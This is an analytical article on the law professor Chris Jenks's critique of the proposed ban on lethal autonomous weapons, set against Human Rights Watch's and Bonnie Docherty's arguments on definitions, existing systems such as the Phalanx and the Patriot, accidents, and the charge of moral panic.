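# Chris Jenks and the campaign to ban killer robots: his critique and the advocates' replies

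## The proposed ban, its authors and its critic

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention, though states have long disputed the exact definition. Human Rights Watch, an international human rights organisation, has asked governments since 2012 to ban such weapons by treaty, and a coalition named the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (the Campaign) has pressed for the same ban since 2013. Chris Jenks, a law professor at Southern Methodist University (SMU) in Dallas and a former US Army lawyer, opposes it. He argues that the advocates stirred up a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat, and that they cannot say which weapons already in service their treaty would outlaw. In July 2013, he said of autonomous weapons in SMU's *Skynet is already here*, "I am not advocating their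 use, but I object to an outright ban."

### The 2012 proposal

Scholars had called for a ban since at least 2004, before Human Rights Watch took up the idea, according to the political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of scientists and philosophers, had proposed a norm against autonomous weapons in 2010. Carpenter still considered Human Rights Watch's arrival a watershed. In her research on weapons campaigns, she found that the presence of Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) best explained which campaigns became prominent.

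Human Rights Watch (2012) announced its position on 19 November 2012 with *Losing Humanity*, a fifty-page report written jointly with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. *Losing Humanity* sorts robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. Human-in-the-loop weapons can select targets and fire only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons can select targets and fire under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons can select targets and fire with no human input.

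The proposed ban covers "fully autonomous weapons", defined as any out-of-the-loop weapon and any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is so limited that the human is effectively absent. Human Rights Watch's examples of such supervision are an operator who has too little time to override the computer and a single operator who watches a swarm of dozens of aircraft. The definition excludes remotely piloted drones because a person decides when they fire. It therefore depends on the quality of supervision, which is a matter of degree, and Human Rights Watch left the exact boundary between acceptable and unacceptable autonomy to "further study".

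Human Rights Watch put the same idea differently in later reports, defining a fully autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. Docherty (2018), in *Banning 'Killer Robots'*, treated a treaty requiring such control as effectively the same as prohibiting weapons that lack it. Jenks worked from the Pentagon's definition, also of November 2012, which he quoted in *A Kellog-Briand Pact for the 21st Century* (2014). Under it, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, no matter how closely anyone supervises it.

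Human Rights Watch and the clinic asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons through a binding treaty and national laws, and to begin legal reviews of any technology that could lead to them. They also asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct. They wrote that the weapons did not yet exist, but that some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. They wanted a ban before the weapons were developed because states are reluctant to give up a weapon they have invested in. Navies and armies already used automatic missile defences, which the two organisations classed as precursors to fully autonomous weapons. Much of their disagreement with Jenks is about this classification.

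### Docherty's case

Most of this argument comes from Bonnie Docherty, a senior researcher in Human Rights Watch's Arms Division who also taught at the Harvard clinic. The acknowledgments of *Losing Humanity* credit her with researching and writing it. She was also lead writer and editor of Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), a point-by-point reply to critics. Human Rights Watch's handout *Reviewing the Record* (2019) names her as principal author of the organisation's reports on the subject.

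Docherty started from international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. Its rule of distinction allows attacks only on lawful targets, and its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. She argued that both rules call for human judgment. In recent wars, fighters have often worn no uniform, so soldiers have had to recognise them by their conduct, which means inferring their intentions. Drawing on the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, she argued that an observer often needs emotions to infer intention, and that machines have none. In her example, a frightened mother runs after her two children near a soldier, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns. The soldier can recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a machine might detect one person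 running at it and two armed people.

The step from "no emotions" to "cannot read intentions" is the weakest in the argument. One reader, who himself wanted a global convention, attacked it in the comments on Duck of Minerva. He asked how much understanding of intention the law demands, how much soldiers typically have, and how anyone knows that a robot could not reach that level. He feared that a campaign built on the limits of AI would get stuck in technical debate and end in codes of ethics. Docherty's wording later softened. In 2012 she wrote that fully autonomous robots "would be incapable" of meeting the legal standards. By 2016 she wrote that they faced "great, if not insurmountable, difficulties" and were unlikely to comply reliably. That claim is a forecast, which technical progress could overturn.

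Judging proportionality is harder than recognizing a target, because a commander has to weigh likely civilian deaths against military gain. The usual legal test is whether a "reasonable military commander" would have launched the attack. Docherty imagined an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, a school bus may appear, and the leader's importance as a target changes during the war. Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two military law specialists who defended the legality of autonomous weapons, answered that humans would still make the subjective decision, but before launching the machine. Human Rights Watch replied that the proportionality of an attack depends on conditions when the attack happens. A commander who launches the machine must therefore rely on a programmer's predictions about situations that no programmer can list in advance.

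Whether that reply succeeds depends on how tightly a commander can confine the weapon. Jenks gave a favourable example in comments to SMU in 2013, saying that an autonomous anti-submarine weapon would worry people less because there are really no civilian submarines. Docherty answered arguments of this kind in 2016, without mentioning him. She recalled that defenders of cluster munitions had also described a lawful use, against a lone military target in an empty desert. Armies then used the munitions in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. Her point about what armies do with a weapon once they own it holds even if the submarine example is sound.

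Next comes accountability. Suppose a fully autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians. Docherty went through everyone a court might blame and found that in most cases nobody would answer for it:

- The machine can commit the act, but it lacks the mental state that a crime requires, and no court can meaningfully punish it.
- The commander did not order the attack. The doctrine of command responsibility reaches superiors who knew or should have known of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. A machine's error is not a crime in that sense, and the commander may have had no way to foresee or stop it.
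- The programmer and the manufacturer did not intend the killing. Victims could sue them, but such suits are expensive, and in the United States the law shields both the government and contractors who built the weapon to its specifications.

A no-fault fund could compensate victims but would not assign blame. "No accountability means no deterrence of future crimes," Docherty told the press when she published a full report on the problem (Common Dreams, 2015).

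The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman thought this the wrong priority. They argued that if machines reduce harm on the battlefield, it would be a mistake to give up that benefit to preserve the principle that some human must always be answerable. Schmitt and Thurnher denied that autonomy creates a gap at all, because a human who does not control a particular engagement may still be responsible for the weapon. Docherty concedes that a commander who recklessly fields a weapon, aware that it may attack civilians, would be liable, as would anyone who deploys or designs one in order to commit a crime. That leaves only attacks that nobody foresaw, so the size of the gap depends on how unpredictable the weapon is.

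Her argument from dignity does not depend on how well the weapon performs, so better sensors would not answer it. Human Rights Watch (2018) argued that even a weapon that adequately protected human life would offend human dignity, because a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life or the significance of its loss, and it reduces the people it targets to objects.

Docherty tied the moral claim to law through the Martens Clause. The Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens proposed the clause at the 1899 Hague Peace Conference to break a deadlock over the powers of occupying armies. Its modern version is in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons,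 so Docherty believes the clause applies to them.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. On a narrow reading, it is a reminder that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. On a broad reading, it is itself a source of law, so a weapon that offends humanity or conscience is illegal for that reason alone. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle position, treating the clause as guidance for interpreting doubtful rules. Human Rights Watch set out all three readings and argued that, at a minimum, states must take humanity and conscience into account. Critics reply that the clause applies only where the law has gaps, and that such gaps are rare.

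Docherty relied partly on opinion polls as evidence of the public conscience. In a 2013 survey of Americans, 68 percent of those with a view opposed the move toward fully autonomous weapons, as did 73 percent of active-duty military personnel. In a 2015 international survey, 56 percent opposed developing and using them and 67 percent supported an international ban, but the sample was only 1,002 people from 54 countries, or fewer than twenty per country on average. Her better evidence is the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before anyone had begun to deploy them. According to Human Rights Watch, shared horror at the prospect helped bring about the ban, although states had not agreed that the lasers broke the core rules of IHL. This precedent supports the clause as a reason to make new law, but it is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons are already illegal.

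### The Campaign, the UN rapporteur and the treaty talks

The Campaign began in April 2013 as a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch. The following month Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, submitted a report on the weapons to the UN Human Rights Council. The Campaign wanted a ban, but Heyns, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*, called for national moratoria, under which each state would hold off while debate continued. His reasons were close to Docherty's. Proportionality, he wrote, takes "distinctively human judgement", and machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have life-and-death powers over people. He added that if the weapons are morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence can justify deploying them.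 By the end of 2016 he too had called for a ban.

Governments took the question to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members restrict particular weapons through separate protocols, such as the laser ban. In November 2013 the 117 states parties agreed to hold a first meeting of experts in May 2014. After three informal meetings, they moved the subject to a formal body, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), in 2017. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. By 2022 Docherty was complaining that the issue was stuck in the CCW and urging states to negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as Common Dreams (2022) reported.

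### Jenks and the exchange

Jenks deployed to Mosul, Iraq, in 2004 as an army lawyer and advised a unit in combat, an experience he drew on in his 2014 essay. According to SMU's *Law Prof. Chris Jenks*, he headed the international law branch of the Army's legal office at the Pentagon before he joined the university in 2012. In 2015 he won a Fulbright grant to study autonomous weapons at Melbourne Law School.

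He returned to government in 2017 and 2018, on leave from SMU, as special counsel to the Defense Department's general counsel. During that time he served twice on the US delegation to the GGE, according to the ICRC's contributor biography, *Chris Jenks*. His main critique was in print by December 2016, before he was a delegate. Readers may still want to bear in mind his military career, as well as Docherty's post at the organisation that coordinated the Campaign. By autumn 2024 he was senior law of war adviser to the Army's legal corps, according to Texas Tech University's *Chris Jenks* (2024).

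The two sides seldom addressed each other directly. Jenks named Human Rights Watch as his target. Docherty, in *Making the Case*, wrote of "critics" and left their names to the notes, where Schmitt, Thurnher, Anderson and Waxman figure prominently. When a member of the Campaign did respond to Jenks's own argument, in an online magazine, it was the coordinator, Mary Wareham. The main dates are these:

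- July 2013: Jenks calls a ban "unrealistic, belated and short-sighted" in his comments to SMU.
- May 2014: Human Rights Watch publishes "Advancing the Debate on Killer Robots", with twelve arguments for a ban.
- 9 June 2014: Jenks's essay on the Kellogg-Briand Pact, the futile interwar treaty against war, appears in *Small Wars Journal*.
- 24 November 2015: Jenks presents his moral panic charge, and a narrower ban of his own, at a seminar announced in the University of Oxford's *Moral Panic and Conceptual Paradoxes* (2015).
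- 9 December 2016: Human Rights Watch publishes *Making the Case*, which expands the 2014 paper and rebuts sixteen of the critics' contentions.
- 15 December 2016: the *Pepperdine Law Review* posts his article, Jenks's *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs* (2016).
- Early 2017: a journalist puts Jenks's objections to Wareham in Inverse's *Does the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots Ignore Killer Robots?*

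*Making the Case* came out six days before the Pepperdine article, so it is not a reply to the published version, but it addresses several arguments that Jenks had been making since 2013.

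## Whether the ban would cover weapons already in use

Jenks's main objection is that the advocates want to forbid something that armies and navies have done for decades. He starts from the shared view that autonomous weapons are worrying because they select and engage targets by themselves. After noting that states had not agreed on a definition, the ICRC based its working definition for a 2014 expert meeting on the same "critical functions". Article 36, a British group in the Campaign, wrote in *Evaluating human control* that a consensus was forming around those functions in Geneva.

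Jenks wrote in the Pepperdine article that militaries have used weapons with this ability since 1980. In the announcement of his University of Oxford talk, he put the number of militaries at more than thirty. His usual examples are defensive. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire gun that protects a ship from incoming missiles. Jenks noted that in 2014 every US Navy surface combat ship carried it, as did the ships of more than twenty allies. The Patriot is a ground-based air defence missile system, which the United States and a dozen allies used.

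Other writers also class such systems as autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Heller (2023) uses the term for the Phalanx and quotes the Pentagon's 2023 definition, which explicitly includes weapons that a supervising operator can override. Carneal's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, a primer from the US think tank Third Way, lists the Phalanx among lethal autonomous weapons.

The title of Jenks's Pepperdine article, *False Rubicons, Moral Panic, & Conceptual Cul-De-Sacs*, refers to two conclusions he draws from this history. The first is that the Campaign's Rubicon, a point of no return named after the river Julius Caesar crossed with his army in 49 BC, is false because states crossed it around 1980. The second is that the debate then reaches a dead end. If the ban covers every weapon that selects and engages targets, states must scrap the guns that defend their ships, and Jenks thinks they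 never will. If it covers only some of them, the advocates must say which, and he argues that they have been unable to. He also blamed this confusion for the slow progress in Geneva.

States banned poison gas, landmines and cluster munitions after armies had used them, so the long history of autonomous weapons is a weaker argument against a ban than the title suggests. The older systems do undermine the claim that the ban is purely preemptive. They also show that advocates need some objection beyond the fact that a machine selects and engages targets, unless they are willing to condemn the Phalanx.

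### Degrees of autonomy

Jenks also complained in 2014 that the call for a ban treats a weapon as either fully autonomous or not autonomous at all. A machine can perform some or all of its functions by itself, including sensing, analysing, deciding and executing. His example was Boomerang, a US Army system that listens for gunfire. Within a second or two of a shot, it locates the source, and a linked system aims a weapon at it. A soldier then decides whether to fire. Jenks wrote that the technology to automate that last step already existed, so only one function separates this setup from an autonomous weapon.

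Autonomy does not require much intelligence either. In his slides for the talk *Human Placebos & The Path to Offensive Autonomous Weapons*, Jenks wrote "Not AI" beside the word. Paul Scharre of the Washington think tank CNAS (2015) told the Geneva delegates much the same, noting that the chess computer Deep Blue is not self-aware but plays chess on its own. Both men expected autonomous weapons to spread first where there are few civilians, such as under water and in the air, and Jenks expected them to spread on land last. If they are right, autonomy will arrive in small steps, with no single moment when weapons cross a line.

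Jenks's charge of all-or-nothing thinking is not quite fair to Human Rights Watch, which sorted weapons into three levels of human involvement in 2012. Its *Making the Case* described automation and autonomy as "different ends of the same spectrum". A prohibition does have to be all-or-nothing in the end, because a given weapon is either lawful or unlawful. Laws often draw a line across a continuous quantity, as a speed limit does, but the real difficulty behind Jenks's complaint is that states have not agreed on a unit for measuring human control over a weapon.

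Someone who accepts that autonomy belongs to a weapon's functions can also conclude that the proposed ban is too narrow. Christian Enemark, a professor who gave evidence to a British parliamentary inquiry, took this view. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, he argued that the term "fully autonomous" overlooks the possibility that handing only some of a weapon's functions to AI already reduces human control to a morally unacceptable level.

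A definition can also be so demanding that no weapon meets it. Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, made this criticism of the British government in a University of Oxford podcast. Britain promised never to adopt autonomous weapons, but hardly any military would want a weapon that met its definition, so Britain gave up little. The advocates therefore need a definition that covers at least some weapons but excludes the Phalanx.

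### The advocates' replies

When *Inverse* put Jenks's point to Wareham, the Campaign's coordinator, she said that Patriot systems were "absolutely not" within the scope of the proposed ban. She added that governments would decide the definitions: "We're not pulling the strings from behind the scenes." Wareham could say what the Campaign wanted, but she could not promise that the governments' definition would exclude the Patriot. *Inverse* does not quote her offering any test that would distinguish the Patriot from the weapons she wanted to ban.

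According to the same article, Jenks argued that drones also meet the Campaign's definition. This is probably the reporter's mistake, since in his 2014 essay Jenks insisted, as Human Rights Watch does, that remotely piloted drones are not autonomous weapons.

Human Rights Watch addressed the missing definition in *Making the Case*, but it was responding to governments, not to Jenks, whose name appears in none of the report's 171 notes. It cited statements by sixteen states, including Britain, France and China, supporting the view that a definition must come before negotiations. Docherty replied that disarmament treaties usually settle their definitions last. Negotiators of the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty borrowed a definition from an existing CCW protocol and were still arguing over it at the final conference. In 2007, a group of states committed to banning cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable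 harm to civilians", but did not settle which munitions those were until the last round of talks.

The cluster munitions case is a good answer to the charge of a dead end. The states that negotiated that treaty began with weapons that armies already had, and they reached agreement even though they did not know at the start exactly which ones they would have to give up. The case does not settle which existing weapons a ban on killer robots would cover, but it shows that negotiations can start before that is decided.

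Docherty also claimed that states already shared a common understanding of fully autonomous weapons. One part of this understanding, she said, was that the weapons do not yet exist. As evidence, she cited at least 25 states that had called them "emerging or developing" technologies at the 2016 meeting. This does not prove her point, because a technology can be emerging while early versions are already in service. Another part was that the weapons select and engage targets without human control. The two parts conflict, because the Phalanx already exists and fits that description when it fires by itself.

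Human Rights Watch keeps such systems outside the ban by calling them automatic instead of autonomous. Docherty drew this distinction while answering a different objection, that a ban would sacrifice military advantages. She wrote that where speed is essential, as in missile defence, automatic systems could stop threats as effectively as fully autonomous ones and more predictably. Quoting the roboticist Noel Sharkey, she described an automatic weapon as one that carries out "a pre-programmed sequence of operations" in a fairly structured environment, whereas a fully autonomous weapon would make complex decisions in a less structured one.

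Frank Sauer, a German political scientist whose organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, was a member of the Campaign, explained the distinction in more detail. In *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016), he wrote that automatic defences are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, fire at inanimate targets, and repeat programmed actions within tight limits. An autonomous weapon would operate for long periods in open, changing surroundings and attack a variety of targets, and it might learn while operating. Sauer thought a treaty could reasonably exempt existing defences "if their sole purpose is to protect human life by exclusively targeting incoming munitions".

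He also conceded that the contrast is "artificial" and leaves out an important grey area, since autonomy is a continuum. But even a reader who agreed with Jenks's 2014 essay wanted a similar contrast. In a comment under the essay, the reader wrote that the Phalanx and the Patriot respond to threats a machine can recognise by physical signs such as a radar signature. He thought an ambush by irregular fighters calls for an accountable human.

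Calling the Phalanx automatic obscures a concession to the critics. Human Rights Watch insisted on control over each attack and rejected the critics' view that careful design and deployment make a weapon predictable enough. But the Phalanx, as Sauer noted, exists for attacks that leave no time for a human decision, and in 2012 Human Rights Watch had treated an operator with too little time to override the computer as effectively absent. If the Phalanx is still acceptable, it must be because its designers and crew can predict what it will shoot at, which is the critics' argument. Docherty could accept that argument for attacks on missiles and shells but reject it for attacks on people. The ban would then depend on what a weapon attacks as well as on how automated it is.

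### Four weapons in service

Four existing types of weapon show how far the distinction works. Two of them are the Harpy, an Israeli munition that flies over an area and searches for enemy radars, and the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun for guarding a border.

| Weapon | Does it select and engage targets by itself? | Does a human decide on each attack? | Automatic or autonomous? |
|---|---|---|---|
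| Phalanx | Yes | No, there is too little time | Automatic |
| Patriot | Yes, in automatic mode | Depends on the mode | Automatic, but it also fires at aircraft |
| Harpy | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Sentry gun | Only if its users let it fire unaided | Depends on the setting | Unclear |

The Phalanx is the easy case as long as it shoots at missiles, but it might not remain so. In a 2014 essay, Jenks wrote that military planners were preparing for attacks on the US Navy by hundreds or thousands of small boats. A gun that fired by itself at crewed boats would fall outside Sauer's exemption, even if it used the same software as the Phalanx. In *The Gathering Swarm* (2017), Jenks predicted that states will build offensive systems to counter increasingly capable defensive ones.

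The Patriot falls outside that exemption because it defends against aircraft as well as missiles, so Wareham's assurance holds only with a broader exception than the one Sauer offered. The Patriot's crew can approve each launch or let the system launch by itself, and outsiders may be unable to tell which happened. Heller likewise reports that a human normally supervises the Lancet and Punisher drones in the war in Ukraine, and that it is unclear whether either has ever operated fully autonomously. Sauer thought that full autonomy would eventually come down to "merely flipping a software switch", which makes a ban hard to verify.

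A treaty could deal with modes by regulating use. For example, it could allow a Patriot crew to approve launches but forbid them to leave the decision to the machine. But Human Rights Watch also wants to ban development and production, which requires classifying the machine before anyone uses it. It proposes stopping research on technology that is useful only for fully autonomous weapons or that its developers explicitly intend for them. A weapon with a human-controlled mode would not meet the first condition, so whether the ban covered it would depend on what its makers admitted they intended.

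The Harpy best supports Jenks's argument. When it detects a radar signal, it checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly, and if not, it can attack without human approval. Applying a fixed rule to an object sounds automatic, but the Harpy also moves over open country waiting for a target to appear, and the signal doesn't show who is near the antenna. Sauer's exemption doesn't cover the Harpy because it doesn't intercept incoming munitions. A ban that included the Harpy would not be purely preemptive, while one that excluded it would permit a weapon that finds and attacks targets by itself. The Harpy is also an exception to Jenks's description of existing systems as defensive, though in 2017 he called them only "largely" defensive.

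Labelling a sentry gun automatic conflicts with the advocates' own moral case. If a soldier must approve each shot, the ban would not cover the gun under either side's definition. If the gun fires by itself, it still fits most of Sauer's marks of an automatic system, because it is stationary, watches a known strip of ground and follows a simple rule. But it targets people, so Docherty's argument from dignity applies in full, however crude the software. Sauer placed automatic systems that target humans at borders in his grey area. Carneal suggests limits on turrets as one of several modest agreements that states could realistically reach.

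The four weapons are easier to classify by whether they target people or objects than by whether they are automatic. The type of target is clear for the Phalanx and the sentry gun but less so for the Patriot. Jenks's narrower proposal also distinguishes weapons by whether they target people or objects.

### The accidents

Jenks cites three fatal accidents as evidence that these weapons are already in service and have killed people by mistake. His accounts of the Patriot shootdowns differ slightly. In 2013 he told SMU that Patriots had shot down an American aircraft in one Gulf war and a British aircraft in the other. His 2014 essay correctly places both shootdowns in the 2003 invasion of Iraq and identifies the aircraft as a US F-18 and a British Tornado. Inverse also dates the British loss, which killed both men aboard, to 2003 and attributes it to a glitch in which the system mistook the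 jet for a missile.

Jenks doesn't mention the Patriot's operators in either of his accounts, but what the accidents prove depends on what those operators did. If the system launched by itself, he has an example of an autonomous weapon killing the wrong people. If an operator approved the launch because the computer had labelled the aircraft a missile, a human was formally in charge, but the machine's error still decided the outcome. That would weaken the shootdowns as evidence that autonomous weapons are already in use, but it would support the advocates' demand for *meaningful* control, since an operator who merely confirms what the screen shows adds little protection.

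The third accident killed nine South African soldiers in 2007. Jenks spoke in 2013 of "what was called a 'robot cannon'", and a year later he called it an autonomous air defence system that had malfunctioned. The word "malfunctioned" does not specify the cause. If a software error made the gun treat soldiers as targets, its target selection failed. But if a mechanical part broke and the gun swung round while firing, it did not select the soldiers as targets, and the same thing could happen to a gun fired by a human. Unless the cause is known, the deaths show that a fast-firing automated gun is dangerous but provide little evidence about letting machines choose targets.

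The Patriot shootdowns are also a problem for the advocates. The system misidentified friendly aircraft as threats twice in one campaign, while performing the kind of task for which the advocates consider automation acceptable. Human Rights Watch defends automatic missile defences as the more predictable alternative, and Wareham said the ban would not cover the Patriot.

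## Whether the campaign spread a moral panic, and whether machines might do better than soldiers

Jenks wrote in the University of Oxford announcement of his 2015 talk that militaries had used weapons like the Patriot for three decades "largely without controversy". He contrasted this with the alarm over killer robots that nobody had built yet, and called that alarm a moral panic.

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made the term "moral panic" famous in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in seaside towns in 1964. Newspapers exaggerated the damage, and the police and courts responded harshly to a modest amount of trouble. In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria for a moral panic. Many people worry about some group or its conduct (concern), they treat those responsible as enemies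 (hostility), and a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real (consensus). The worry exceeds the actual danger (disproportion), and it flares up and dies down quickly (volatility).

The reaction to killer robots fits this description only in part. Polls show concern and a fair amount of consensus. Hostility is harder to find, because people fear a machine rather than a group of their neighbours. The worry also did not die down quickly. The Campaign began in 2013, and in August 2026 the Jesuit humanitarian worker Eberechukwu Owuamanam was still asking states for a treaty in *The machines must not choose who dies*, in support of Pope Leo XIV's call to "disarm" AI. The charge of moral panic therefore depends mostly on whether the alarm is out of proportion.

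### The charge and the phrases behind it

In the Pepperdine article, Jenks accused the Campaign of inciting panic "by casting into the indeterminate future" in order to start a discussion and eventually win a ban. He granted that this had been "effective marketing", but thought it had also ruined the discussion, because governments spent their time on imaginary machines.

In his 2014 essay, Jenks asked readers to "dispense with references to the terminator and skynet". A year earlier, SMU had headed its article about his views "Skynet is already here" and opened it with the plot of *The Terminator*. Press officers evidently use the comparison readily, even when publicising a critic of the Campaign.

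For the Oxford talk, Jenks gave two examples of alarming language: that lethal autonomous weapons are "almost a reality" and that they "will leave humans utterly defenceless". He credited both to reports by the United Nations and human rights groups. The second phrase is from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who supports a ban, in *Robotics* (2015), a collection of comments by four researchers in the journal *Nature*. Jenks seems to have mistaken one scientist's signed opinion for the finding of an official report.

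Russell's sentence is no milder in context. He imagined tiny flying machines, each carrying a one-gram explosive charge that could pierce a skull. Since only physics would limit their size and speed, he expected armies to deploy them by the million and concluded that people would have no defence. He did not discuss countermeasures that armies might develop. The Independent then spread the warning to a wider public under the headline *Robots will 'become lethal' and leave us 'absolutely defenceless', leading professor warns*, which changed one of his words. This is good evidence that some supporters of a ban used frightening forecasts, but it is not evidence about the Campaign's own reports.

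Statements close to "almost a reality" are easier to find among the advocates. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) wrote that several countries, most notably the United States, "are coming close to producing the technology" for complete autonomy. But the same report cited experts who expected the weapons in 20 to 30 years, which is too far off to count as "almost". Amnesty International's *Ban killer robots before their use in policing puts lives at risk* (2015) said rapid advances were bringing the weapons "closer to reality", and added that nobody had yet deployed any without some human oversight. According to The New York Times, Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 that no country used the weapons but that the technology was available or soon would be. Steve Goose, the arms director of Human Rights Watch (2013), used the most dramatic language, warning that killer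 robots might turn "from a science fiction nightmare to a deadly reality".

Jenks's claim that autonomous weapons have been in service since 1980 weakens his complaint about the timing, because it would make "almost a reality" an understatement. His complaint makes more sense if it is about the kind of weapon people picture. Bächle and Bareis (2025) support him on that point, writing in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* that weapons completely beyond human control "largely represent a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality". It is too soon to call the experts' forecast of 20 to 30 years wrong, because that period will not end until 2032 at the earliest.

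### What the public thinks, and why

Jenks was not the first to accuse the advocates of frightening people. In 2013 the law professor Gregory McNeal wrote on the legal blog Lawfare that Human Rights Watch relied on "scare tactics" to simplify complex questions. He thought Tom Malinowski, then the organisation's Washington director, had fairly summed up a fear campaign when he said that policymakers should know how "horrified" the public would be.

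Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had studied weapons campaigns, called the criticism "specious" in a post on Duck of Minerva. She was answering McNeal, but her evidence bears on Jenks's version too. She reasoned that if the label "killer robots" creates the fear, people should be more afraid when they read it. She tested this in a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. Half read a question about machines choosing targets, worded in dry military language about "weapons", and the other half read about "lethal robots". Another question asked about a campaign against either "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots". The wording changed the answers only slightly, within the margin of error. Carpenter concluded that the advocates were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it".

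Carpenter's experiment is good evidence that the label had no large effect. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of about six percentage points, so she could have missed a small effect. The experiment also could not show where the fear came from, since both groups had lived with decades of films about murderous machines. Carpenter did find that the name influenced media coverage, which campaigners had told her was its purpose. On her evidence, the name drew reporters' attention, which fits Jenks's remark about marketing, but it did not make readers more afraid.

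Human Rights Watch reports that 68 percent of Americans oppose the weapons, but this figure, from Carpenter's polling, leaves out people with no opinion. Nearly 40 percent of all respondents were strongly opposed, compared with the 48 percent that Human Rights Watch gives for those with a view. About four-fifths of respondents must therefore have had a view, so total opposition was roughly 55 percent of everyone asked. That is still a majority, and close to the 56 percent in the 2015 international survey. In that survey, the leading reason for opposition, which 34 percent of the whole sample gave, was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, a moral objection that does not require believing in a robot uprising.

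Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military technology, suspected that such polls measure a first reaction. In two survey experiments published in 2016, he gave Americans different circumstances to consider before asking for their opinion. They were noticeably more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them, and much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops. Opposition in the abstract is therefore real, but it depends on the circumstances. This makes the polls weaker evidence of a settled public conscience. It also weakens the claim of a panic, because people in a panic do not usually change their minds when someone explains the trade-off.

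### Whether the alarm hurt the ban

Researchers who sympathise with the Campaign have since supported Jenks's complaint that the alarm was self-defeating. Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, asked why ten years of campaigning had produced no treaty, despite the backing of almost two hundred organisations and more than twenty Nobel Peace Prize laureates. The campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each won a ban in much less than a decade by strongly stigmatising the weapon. Solovyeva and Hynek argued that this method fails with autonomous weapons because the category is unusually complex. The Campaign had to simplify it in order to stigmatise it, and science fiction filled the gaps. This gave the public a distorted picture and allowed opponents to dismiss the whole case as fantasy.

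Some opponents did just that. *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film that Russell helped make, shows swarms of miniature drones using facial recognition to hunt people and warns that "they cannot be stopped". Lee (2017), an ethicist at the University of Portsmouth, compared the film to the panic that H. G. Wells's stories had caused a century earlier.

But the lack of a treaty has an explanation unrelated to the campaign's tone. The CCW works by consensus, and states with large weapons programmes have little wish to give them up. Willing states negotiated the landmine and cluster munitions treaties outside the CCW. Showing that alarm caused the failure would require a comparable but calmer campaign on autonomous weapons that did better, and there has not been one. Solovyeva and Hynek acknowledged that a more impartial Campaign would have lost its sense of urgency. Without that urgency, governments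 might never have taken up the subject.

### Frightened soldiers and the Mosul example

If autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, the alarm about them is out of proportion, whatever its tone. Jenks argued in 2014 that they might. He wrote that soldiers under fire are scared and short of time and information, and that training reduces these effects but never removes them.

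Jenks cited figures on the New York City police, whose firearms training he considered possibly the most thorough of any large American city's. According to Jenks, a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that 18 percent of officers' shots hit the suspect during an exchange of gunfire, compared with 30 percent when the suspect did not shoot back. Incoming fire seems to make officers less accurate, but most shots miss even without it, so distance, movement and the difficulty of aiming a pistol probably matter as well. The figures measure only how often officers hit the person they were shooting at, not whether they should have been shooting at that person.

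Jenks's other example comes from his own deployment in Mosul, where he learned that a soldier who doesn't see the muzzle flash usually has no idea where a shot came from. Iraqi soldiers often responded by firing automatic weapons in every direction. Jenks asked readers to imagine that they lived in Mosul with their families and that someone shot at a joint American and Iraqi patrol in their neighbourhood. He asked whether they would prefer the Iraqis' wild firing or Boomerang, the acoustic gunfire detector, returning fire by itself.

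Almost anyone would choose Boomerang, but Jenks left out the existing American practice, in which a soldier still decides whether to fire. That practice already prevents the wild shooting. Full automation would save only the moment the soldier needs to decide, and it would remove the one person who might notice a mistake.

A person who fires on a patrol is usually a lawful target, so in this example locating the shot largely settles whom the patrol may attack. But the shot could have come from an allied soldier on the next street or a householder scaring off looters, or the gunman could be at the window of a room full of children. A detector that only locates gunfire cannot establish these facts, on which the rules of distinction and proportionality depend. The example is a good argument for giving soldiers better sensors, but it supports letting the machine fire only where there is no doubt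 about who is shooting and nobody else is nearby.

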